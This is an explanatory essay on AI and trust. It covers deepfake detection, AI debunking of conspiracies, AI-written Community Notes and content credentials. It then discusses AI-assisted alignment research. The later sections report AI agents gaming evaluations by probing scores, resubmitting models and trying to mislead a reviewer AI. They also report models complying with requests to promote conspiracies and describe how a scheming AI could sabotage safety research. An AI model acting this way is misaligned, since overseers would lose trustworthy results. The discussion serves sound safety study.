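### When real recordings look fake

People are now poor at telling AI-made video from real video. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed people silent five-second clips of someone speaking, some genuine and some made by seven recent video generators. Viewers recognized 52.6 percent of the fakes and 76 percent of the genuine clips.

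If viewers did equally well when one clip in a hundred was fake, then out of 1,000 clips they would catch about five of the ten fakes but also reject about 238 genuine clips, so almost 98 percent of the clips they called fake would be genuine.

Software did little better on these videos. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. One detector scored 94.3 on an older set of fakes but 49.8 on the new ones, where even the best scored only 69.7. The detectors had learned from videos with altered faces, while the new generators make the whole scene. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that most of the chatbots they tested could not identify AI-made media, even when the chatbots had made it themselves.

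People also struggle to detect fake still images and voices. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), a review of human performance, reports that untrained people do little better than chance on high-quality fake faces. In one study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80 percent of the time.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) compares how well listeners could tell real speech from fake in 2021 and 2026. Their accuracy on fake speech hardly changed, at about 72 percent, but their accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7 to 64.1 percent because they had become more suspicious. Detection software was right 94.5 percent of the time. Even at that accuracy, about 85 percent of the recordings it flagged would be genuine if one recording in a hundred were fake.

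This suspicion helps anyone caught on a genuine recording. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit the *liar's dividend*. As people learn that recordings can be forged, a politician can more plausibly dismiss a real one. Warning the public about fakes can make this worse. The listening test shows the kind of doubt that makes such denials plausible, but it does not show how often they succeed, and people may be less suspicious when nobody has asked them to look for fakes.

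### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth. The effect lasted at least two months. Many researchers had thought that evidence could not change such beliefs because they served emotional or social needs.

To learn why it worked, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the experiment and changed one feature at a time.

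| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to use no facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only removing the facts made a clear difference. In a second experiment, a single written message reduced belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for the full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about an unrelated topic. The method also worked on people with little trust in AI, whose belief fell by about 10.7 points more than in the control group, so the remedy may need less trust than one might expect, at least among people willing to take part in a study. The remedy is only partial, since fewer than a quarter of the believers in the second experiment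 ended up thinking the theory more likely false than true.

The same technique can spread the beliefs it was meant to reduce. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to discuss with GPT-4o a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version without safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favor. Ordinary GPT-4o was about as persuasive in both directions. People trusted AI more after either kind of conversation, and trust rose more when the AI had argued for the theory.

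Other results from these experiments favor the truth. When the AI later corrected its false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. An instruction to use only accurate information reduced the AI's ability to promote conspiracies by about two-thirds but barely reduced its ability to debunk them. Debunking also made people much less willing to post in favor of a theory, while promoting one had little effect on what they would post. But the researchers immediately corrected everyone they had misled, whereas someone who hears a falsehood from a chatbot at home may never see a correction.

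Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, so this remedy already reaches many people. The Brennan Center found that popular chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracies. But chatbots can help only those who ask, and developers decide how they answer. When Costello and colleagues told four newer models to promote conspiracies, GPT-5.2 mostly refused, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied.

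### AI-written Community Notes

On the social network X, volunteers write short corrections called Community Notes and rate one another's work. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Since September 2025, anyone who passes a quality test has been able to run an AI that writes notes, but human ratings still decide which ones appear.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI fact-checker for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 written by humans. Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about ten points higher on a 100-point scale, but right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher. The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where a good fact-checker would be especially useful.

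*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI writers have helped increase the daily number of published notes by 86 percent. A single AI writer, run by X's Community Notes team, produced 52 percent of the notes that X showed in June 2026. Since February, X's chatbot Grok has also drafted notes that volunteers then improve, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted systems similar to Community Notes, and Meta has stopped using professional fact-checkers in the United States.

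Notes reduce the spread of misleading posts. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which they cut reposts by 46 percent. But notes often come late. Half of the posts that AI writers receive through the largest and fastest feed are already more than three hours old. The need for agreement also keeps most notes from appearing. Even among human notes with enough ratings to judge, only about one in ten are shown. The rule protects the system's reputation for fairness, but it also makes notes least likely to appear on the most divisive subjects.

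### Proof of origin

*Content credentials* record where a file came from, as an alternative to checking it for signs of forgery. A camera or editing program attaches a digitally signed record of how a picture was made and changed. If anyone alters the record, the signature no longer matches.

In 2023, Leica sold the first consumer camera with content credentials. *Dream machine* (2026) lists support in professional cameras from Sony, Nikon and Canon and in Adobe's main editing programs, and some image generators label their output the same way. But the public may still not see the credentials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that people have to choose to use them, and that screenshots and most uploads remove them.

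A missing credential is weak evidence that content is fake. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that removing credentials will be pointless only if people treat their absence as suspicious, and that requires nearly all genuine content to have them.

| Genuine images that carry credentials | Chance that an image without one is fake |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 1% |
| 90% | about 9% |
| 99% | about 50% |

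Even when nine out of ten genuine images have credentials, an image without them is still probably real.

A valid credential doesn't prove that a picture is truthful, either. A photographer can stage a scene and sign the result. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) explains that a credential's value depends on how much the viewer trusts the signer. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) warns that supporters have sometimes oversold the standard, which its designers never meant as a test of authenticity. If people treat it as one and a signed fake fools them, they may stop trusting the credentials that work.

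### Who owns the fact-checker

Miller and colleagues work for SpaceXAI, which owns X and makes Grok, the model behind the largest AI note writer. One company therefore runs the platform and supplies most of the corrections on it. The company has accepted real limits on its AI writer, which follows the same rules as everyone else's. The code is public, volunteers can vote its notes down, and outsiders can study the data for signs of bias.

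Raters can catch a biased note more easily than a missing one, because they would have nothing to reject if the AI ignored falsehoods that its owner liked. Human volunteers can write the missing notes, and in June they were the only ones to propose notes on 30 percent of the posts that ended up with a published note. That protection will weaken if volunteers leave the work to the AI.

A private chatbot has no such raters. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that even if everyone can use the same persuasive AI, the company that decides what it will argue for may gain power. An honest system can also look partisan. In the voter experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, the AI made more false claims when it supported right-wing candidates, even though the researchers had told it to stick to facts. Voters on the right could reasonably doubt that such a model would judge their side fairly.

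Public institutions could help by testing these systems and warning people about foreign operations. But cooperation between the US government, the states and technology companies had weakened before the midterms, according to *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026). More capable AI doesn't repair those relationships, and a false story about any of the partners can damage them further.

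### A contest without a clear end

The contest between detectors and generators looks permanent, because detectors search for flaws that generators leave behind, and each new generator leaves different ones. Nothing limits the number of new fakes, so this case lacks one of the main conditions for a safe endpoint.

Better fact-checking won't end the contest over persuasion either. In the conspiracy experiments, the AI could mislead people even when nearly everything it said was true, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. A checker that examines one claim at a time would approve each of those facts.

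Credentials could produce a more lasting result. Better video generators don't make a secure signature easier to forge, though mathematicians or AI may find a weakness in the signature method. Credentials could permanently settle which organization published a recording, though people would still argue about what it means.

In the most plausible good outcome, forgeries and misleading arguments would become like email spam, which never stopped but became tolerable with filters. People would still encounter them, but most could find out where a recording came from and get an honest answer from some source they trusted. Unlike a spam filter, which works for people who know nothing about its maker, a fact-checker has to keep its audience's trust while telling some of them that they are wrong.

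### Agreeing on how to agree

Suppose a country considers a law requiring phones to sign every photo and video and platforms to preserve the signatures. The law needs 60 percent support. Today 65 percent of people trust the agency that would run the system, but forgeries and false accusations of forgery reduce that share by three percentage points a year. If people support the law only when they trust the agency, the country has a year and eight months to pass it. If AI designs a much better standard after three years, only 56 percent will accept it.

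Then someone publishes an unsigned but genuine video of the opposition leader taking a bribe. She calls it a fake. The government says the dispute proves the country needs the law, but her supporters conclude the law is a plan to certify evidence against her. Engineers publish a demonstration that the system works, but her supporters don't trust them. The country needs some agreement about facts to pass the law, but it wanted the law because that agreement was disappearing.

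The parties might get around this problem by starting with something smaller. Both fear forged videos of their own leaders, so each can sign its official speeches and have an organization its own supporters trust confirm the signatures. This requires neither a law nor trust in the government. A voter who believes nothing the other party says can still check whether a speech came from that party.

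That would not settle the argument about the bribe. The opposition leader will never sign that video, and the person who filmed it used a phone that didn't sign recordings. Such recordings will be credible only if nearly every phone signs what it records, so the country still needs the law. But after an election or two in which both parties have relied on signatures, a revised law that lets several rival organizations check them might win back the missing four points.

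It might also fail, because some politicians gain more from confusion than they lose to forgeries. A leader who takes bribes is safer if voters believe that any video could be fake. The parties are therefore most likely to agree on a standard before a damaging recording appears, while neither knows which of them the standard will hurt.

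## AI-assisted alignment: when the repairer may be faulty

In alignment, people may accept a remedy that doesn't work, whereas the concern with misinformation is that they may reject one that does. The hope is that AI systems will do much of the research on making later AI systems safe, but the systems doing the research may have the fault they are supposed to fix. Alignment therefore tests the technical half of premise 5, which concerns the AI systems that supply the remedy.

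### OpenAI's automated researcher

The best-known version of this plan dates from July 2023, when OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI far more capable than people. The team's goal, quoted in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* (2025), was "to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then run this automated researcher with vast amounts of computing power and use it to align stronger systems step by step.

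In its best-known experiment, the team trained a large model on a small model's answers, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the first draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, was one of the researchers.

The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team before it could build an automated researcher, so nobody learned whether the plan would work. Leike complained that OpenAI had put new products ahead of safety, then joined Anthropic and kept working on the same idea there.

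### Two feedback loops

According to Carlsmith's essay, such a plan has to keep the strongest AI a developer has built within the *safety range*, which extends up to the strongest AI the developer could handle safely. The developer is in trouble once its AI goes beyond that range.

Two feedback loops affect this race. In the capability loop, researchers use AI to help build more capable AI, which then helps them build still more capable AI. In the safety loop, people use AI they can already handle safely to learn how to handle a stronger system, then use that system to learn how to handle the next one. The safety loop has to keep pace with the capability loop or help people restrain it.

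Alignment research is the most important use of AI in the safety loop, but AI could also secure computers against an AI that tried to escape, forecast the dangers of the next model, or help rival governments check that each was keeping an agreement.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's best system is at level 100 and its safety range extends to 120. If researchers raise both by two levels a month, the margin stays at 20. Then AI doubles capability work to four levels a month. If safety work still depends on people and stays at two, the margin disappears in ten months. If AI speeds up safety work to three levels a month, the margin lasts 20 months, and at four it never shrinks. AI can therefore make safety research much faster and still leave the developer worse off, if it speeds up capability work more.

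### The sweet spot and the zone beyond it

The safety loop would work best in what Carlsmith calls the *sweet spot*, where AI systems are capable enough to improve safety enormously but cannot take power from people, given the precautions in place. For example, an AI might be able to discover a better method of oversight but not to break out of the computers it runs on. Better precautions make the sweet spot larger, because people can then safely use more capable systems.

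Carlsmith uses the term "spicy zone" for the stage at which AI systems have become capable enough to disempower humanity and people depend on them choosing not to. Entering this zone is a step risk, meaning a risk that comes from the transition itself. The danger grows if there are many ways for the systems to take over, or if a few copies could do it without help from the rest. Carlsmith thinks AI could continue to help with safety there, but only if researchers had already learned enough about shaping its motives.

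There may be no sweet spot, because any AI good enough to transform safety research might also be good enough to take over. If one exists, the capability loop might carry developers through it in a few weeks. They might also fail to get useful safety work out of the systems during that time, or not realize that they had reached it.

### How the repair could fail

Carlsmith's longer essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, focuses on AI that can do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building such an AI safely is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, so if people could build a safe superintelligence unaided, they could build this AI safely too. The remaining work would then go much faster. People could still supervise the AI, and Carlsmith does not assume that they would hand the whole problem over to it.

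The plan could fail even if the AI did not want to deceive anyone. If researchers cannot tell its good work from its bad work, they cannot train it to do better or know which results to use.

The AI could also do bad work deliberately. Researchers call an AI system *scheming* if it strategically pursues a hidden goal. A scheming system might slip errors into its research or hold back its best ideas. It might do this only in safety research, while doing excellent work on making AI more capable. Its developers could then mistake the sabotage for ordinary slow progress on alignment.

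An AI's work needs much stricter checking if the AI may be scheming. Similarly, a scientist reviewing a paper by someone trying to publish a false result has to suspect every table, rather than just look for the ordinary mistakes an honest colleague might make. Carlsmith sees three ways to cope: scheming may not arise in the systems people want to use, researchers may learn to detect and prevent it, or they may get safe and useful work even from a schemer. He finds the last option quite scary because it depends so heavily on checking the work itself.

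Finally, there may not be enough time. AI might become good at capability research well before it becomes good at alignment research, or a company might have a trustworthy AI researcher but give it too little computing power. Alignment is also a young field, with few good examples to train an AI on and few experts to correct it. Carlsmith has no clever answer to these problems beyond people doing the work and making the time for it.

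### Work that people can check and work they can't

The checking problem is more serious in some kinds of research than in others. In some work, a single number, such as a test score, measures progress. Much of ordinary science has no single measure, but it has experiments and proofs, and people have a fairly good record of judging those. In philosophy or long-range forecasting, people can do little except think and argue, and Carlsmith considers their record there much weaker.

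Research on AI capabilities relies mostly on numbers and experiments. A good deal of alignment research does too, but some of it raises harder questions, such as whether researchers can learn anything about a model that could take over from tests on today's models. Carlsmith hopes to automate the experimental part first and use it to improve the methods for checking the rest.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that the two parts separate so neatly. They assume for the sake of argument that the AI is not scheming. They call a task *crisp* if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on it, and *fuzzy* if there are no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically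 misjudge, because an AI that learns from human approval will learn the same errors.

Even experiments that look clear-cut involve judgment calls. In one example, an AI working as a researcher writes a test for scheming and saves it as scheming_test.py. If the model being tested can see the file name, the name reveals what the test is looking for. A person would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a human reviewer might not think to check for it.

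When reviewers catch one kind of mistake, training makes the AI less likely to repeat it, so the mistakes that remain are increasingly the kind reviewers miss. AI can also produce far more research than people have time to read, and that research may eventually rely on arguments no person can follow.

### Why nobody can wait for the bug report

People fix most software by trial and error. If a patch crashes the program or fails to stop the next attack, engineers write another. Science often corrects itself similarly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the ether, the invisible substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. This mistaken belief killed no one, and experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity eventually overturned it.

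A mistaken conclusion that an AI is safe could lead a company to deploy it, and the first clear evidence of the mistake might be a catastrophe. The contrast with software isn't absolute, since some software flaws stay hidden for decades and developers learn a lot from the misbehavior of current models. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this misbehavior is often easy to catch, because the written reasoning of many models reveals their intentions, but they doubt that methods tested on such models will still work on ones that surpass people.

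An automated research program would also have to combine its many results into one judgment about whether the next system is scheming, and even correct results can mislead at this step. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a new system is scheming. AI researchers devise ten tests, each of which an honest system always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. If the system passes all ten and the tests are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1 percent.

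If there is also a 10 percent chance that all ten tests depend on the same false assumption and provide no evidence, the chance that the system is scheming is about 9 percent, roughly 90 times the earlier figure. A thousand more tests of the same kind would leave it at about 9 percent. Human researchers share assumptions too, but thousands of copies of one AI, all with the same training, may share many more.

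### AI agents that did alignment research

Experiments in 2026 gave strong evidence that AI can do the checkable part of alignment work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, returned to the problem OpenAI's team had studied. They used small open models, and the stronger model had about eight times as many parameters as the weaker one.

The aim was to train the stronger model well using only the weaker one's unreliable answers. Wen and colleagues scored each method by what fraction it closed of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. If the weak model got 60 percent of questions right and the strong model trained on correct answers got 80 percent, a method would score 0.5 if its strong model got 70 percent.

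Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and scored 0.23 at best. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results with one another, and reached 0.97 in five days at a cost of about $18,000. Although the comparison favors the agents, which were free to invent new methods and worked a combined 800 hours, their score is close to the maximum.

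The agents' best method also worked on math and coding problems, but another that did well on the original problem failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system, the result improved by half a point, which could have been chance.

The agents also cheated in ways the researchers hadn't predicted. They could not see the correct answers, only the overall score for a set of predictions. Some worked out the answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. On the coding problems, the agents were supposed to learn from the weak model, but some ran the programs to see whether they worked. The researchers blocked some of these tricks, and the agents found others. Wen and colleagues conclude that the hard part of alignment research is shifting from having ideas to designing measurements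 that agents can't exploit.

### Ten failures and 28 human researchers

In a larger experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents could correct specific kinds of bad behavior. They assigned five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to each of ten alignment failures for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five tests and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

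| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap to a perfect score that the best method closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits the measure of success instead of doing the task | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows is false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
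| Social bias | Treats people differently because of their demographic group | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

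In all ten cases, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The agents made the least progress on sycophancy and concealed uncertainty. Both would be serious faults in an AI researcher, because its supervisors need to be told when they are wrong and when the answer isn't known.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair contest, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Agents did equally well with or without a human idea to start from.

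The experiment closest to the full plan used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best solution used about 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score on a safety audit covering the ten failures. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training closed 72 percent. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the two models differed only slightly in capability.

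Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Ten times, an agent imitated the format of a test in its training data, and eight times, an agent tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposals. Only the resubmissions ever worked. These are only the cases that the monitoring caught, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying very hard to hide. Recent models have also become harder to oversee in general.

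Another version of the paper has a more cautious and more accurate title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The agents needed good tests to optimize for, and when they optimized for only one, the improvement did not carry over to others. A new kind of failure has no tests yet. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. Alignment research could then fall behind capability research even with equally good AI.

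### How fast the capability loop is turning

METR, which evaluates AI systems, provides the clearest evidence on the capability loop. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

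The doubling is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main calculation gives 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration.

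Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

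Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not part of the investigation, estimates how much more. Progress comes from both computing power and ideas, so if computing power grows no faster than before, ideas have to improve models perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding ideas takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, speeding up progress from ideas two- to threefold takes four to nine times as much work, because that progress then depends on the square root of the work. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now speeds up each researcher's work about tenfold, close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff informally report.

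Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit an obstacle.

Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant speedup in the company's progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to the news site Decrypt. People still had to guide or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports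 that AI agents already control part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models.

These statements are compatible. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to maintain its old pace. AI could then account for much of the progress without making it any faster. The October report may also have been out of date by the end of November. The two companies may be at different stages or measuring different things, and the published evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

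METR's estimate concerns capability on well-specified tasks, the kind that AI researchers do best. It does not show that safety research has sped up too. If the safety loop lags, doubling the pace of capability progress halves the time a developer spends in the sweet spot, for example from a year to six months.

### Whether untrusted AI can certify its own repair

Some critics think the plan has its steps in the wrong order. Leahy and co-authors, whom Carlsmith quotes, argue that people must achieve alignment before they can safely and effectively use AI to achieve it. They say the problem "gets implicitly solved" somewhere in the plan, and nobody explains how. As of early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, thought people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence and should first find ways to make humans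 smarter.

If these critics are right, AI would speed up the dangerous work while people still had to do the protective work, so there would be no safety loop comparable to the capability loop. The 2026 experiments count against the strongest version of this view, because AI produced useful alignment research even though nobody had proved it was aligned. They are weaker evidence against the claim that AI can't help with the hardest part of alignment, because they all used tasks with scores.

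The objection is strongest when an AI checks its own work or that of a closely related model. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on ten failures, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, checked the code for rule-breaking and reviewed the suspected cheating. A blind spot in the model could have affected all three steps. But the results did not depend entirely on the model's judgment, because a separate evaluator ran the tests and the operating system blocked the agents from accessing the hidden test.

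An untrusted AI can contribute a proof or a training method to alignment research if others test it. But its opinion that the next system is safe is worth little unless people have some independent reason to believe it. A shop owner with a bookkeeper of doubtful honesty has a similar problem. Someone else can count the cash every night, but the owner has only the bookkeeper's opinion on whether a large customer will pay next year.

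Supporters of gradual bootstrapping hope to supply that reason one generation at a time. People establish that today's system isn't scheming, use it to study a slightly stronger one, and repeat. If each step is small, the older system may still understand the newer one well enough to judge it. Carlsmith thinks people have "a real shot" at making this work, and Claude Sonnet 5's near success in aligning a slightly stronger model is some evidence for it.

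Small errors could add up, however. If each generation's assessment has a 3 percent chance of wrongly approving a scheming system, there is about a 26 percent chance of at least one such mistake over ten generations. After that, the schemer would be helping to judge its successors. For bootstrapping to succeed, the checking has to improve with each generation, or at least not get worse as the systems become harder to understand.

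Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to supervise AI on questions whose answers people can't easily check. The first is to train it on questions with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an AI that learned to predict the results of honesty tests might also learn to design good ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, training on their results won't teach the AI to design tests that do. The second, *scalable oversight*, breaks a hard judgment into easier ones. Two AI systems might debate a claim until they disagreed on only a single point, which a person could check. This may not help with a safety assessment, where the difficulty is often in combining many uncertain results that depend on one another.

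They also suggest ways to measure how well checking works before anyone depends on it. One team could use AI to hide errors in a body of research while another team, also using AI, tries to find them. Or researchers could give an AI the early notes from a project that ended after the AI's training cutoff, and see whether it reached the project's eventual conclusions. These tests would provide data on how often people fail to supervise such work, which would at least replace some of the argument about whether they can.

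### Using the window to buy time

Others see the sweet spot mainly as a good time to halt capability work. In the earlier example, people working without AI extended the safety range by two levels a month, and people working with it extended it by three. A five-month halt before AI can help would therefore add ten levels to the margin, while the same halt in the sweet spot would add 15. If developers can halt only once, Carlsmith thinks there is a case for waiting until AI can help. Amodei gives a similar reason for supporting a slowdown in 2026 after seeing little point in one in 2023.

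A halt also keeps the safety loop at its current pace, because safety researchers can't use the stronger systems that developers are holding back. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that every developer has its own safety range and its own strongest system. If one company stops in the sweet spot and a rival doesn't, the rival may still build something that neither can control.

Carlsmith is wary of plans to race toward the danger and slow down at the last moment. The race builds momentum, and the sweet spot is close to the point where AI could take over, so a company that misjudged its position might slow down too late. He adds that slowing down early may not reduce developers' ability to do so later. An early slowdown could give companies and governments practice in coordinating, and leave them with the agreements and monitoring equipment they would need for a longer one.

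## Which problems can be left to later AI

*Deferral* means leaving a problem for later, more capable AI to solve. It might seem right for every problem except alignment, which means getting AI to do what people intend. The reasoning is that a misaligned superintelligence, far more capable than people, would take over and other problems wouldn't matter, while an aligned one could solve them.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept this reasoning for many problems but not all. They expect AI to bring a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. Their example of work that can wait is searching for new drugs by hand. If AI will soon find drug candidates much faster, a search that starts today matters only until that AI arrives.

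### When waiting fails

Some problems arise before the AI that could solve them. A few people might use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country or an AI company. Superintelligence could not then restore the balance of power, because the same people would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger probably arises before the danger of AI taking over by itself, since it is easier for AI to help people who already have some power than to seize power alone.

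People can sometimes postpone a problem until later AI can help solve it. For example, if governments agreed not to send probes to settle other star systems, they would have time to ask superintelligence how to share those systems.

The best chance to deal with some other problems comes before they arise. The last major treaty on outer space has hardly changed in almost 60 years, so the next one may still apply when space becomes far more valuable. The norms governments are now setting for autonomous weapons could also affect how many armed drones they build later.

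Some solutions take a long time to put in place. Treaties take years to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives stay in their jobs for years, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may have been chosen long before.

Finally, some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will gain, just as people can insure a house only before it burns down. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future resources to a 20 percent chance of controlling all of them. But once one country had won, it would have no reason to share.

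Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which two countries each have an even chance of winning 10,000 units of resources and otherwise end up with one. (AGI is AI that can do most mental work as well as people.) Suppose each country values proportional gains equally, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth only as much to each country as a guaranteed 100 units, but an even split would give each 5,000.

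Both countries would still prefer the even split unless one thought its chance of winning was above about 92 percent. But the total benefit of a deal shrinks as the winner becomes clearer. In a November 2026 podcast, researchers at Forethought discussed how SpaceX could give the United States about 99 percent of the world's space launch capacity. A lead like that could make an American government much less interested in sharing.

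An early agreement might not last, because a country that became sure of winning would have a strong reason to break it. Forethought suggests that each side could watch the other's growth and retaliate against small violations, or that both could build AI systems to enforce the terms. Nobody has tested such systems, and a country might gain a decisive lead in secret.

### Changing the help itself

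People can change when superintelligent help arrives, how good it is and who has access to it, but deferring a problem to that help means treating its arrival as a fixed event.

People could make AI useful sooner by collecting good data on a problem or working out precise questions for AI to answer. When progress is very rapid, a few months could determine whether the remedy arrives before the hazard. Governments could also change the purchasing and privacy rules that keep officials from using the best models for sensitive work. MacAskill told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that he expects governments to be much slower than companies to use AI advice.

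Good advice takes more than intelligence. A brilliant adviser could tell a president only what they wanted to hear, or help a minister gain power at the public's expense. Developers can train AI to challenge its users and to refuse to help them gain power in this way, and the standards they set now may carry over to later systems. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* recommends an independent organization to test AI systems for these traits.

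Access to superintelligence may matter even more. If only a few company leaders and officials can use it, everyone else will depend on their goodwill. MacAskill and Moorhouse favor wider access, except to particularly dangerous knowledge, such as how to design a biological weapon.

### A short test

These points suggest four questions to ask before leaving a problem to later AI:

1. Can people live with the damage until capable AI arrives?
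2. Will the important choices still be open then?
3. Will there be enough time for the steps AI can't speed up?
4. Will the people who control the AI use it to solve the problem, and will its advice be good?

A problem can safely be left to later AI only if the answer to all four questions is yes. Otherwise, people have to do at least part of the work now.

| Problem | Tolerable damage | Choices still open | Time for slow steps | Help available |
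|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slow-growing disease | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people prepare | Probably |
| AI that may have moral status | Unknown | Some | Perhaps | Doubtful |
| Concentration of power | No | No | No | No |

Suppose a disease affects 100,000 people and the number grows by 2 percent a year. After five years it will affect about 110,000. The delay is terrible for those patients, but society can bear it, and a cure will work as well then as it would today. Society can therefore leave the search for a drug to later AI, but preparations for human trials can't wait, because the trials and regulatory approval will still be slow. Hospitals can start recruiting patients and training staff before anyone knows which drug they will test.

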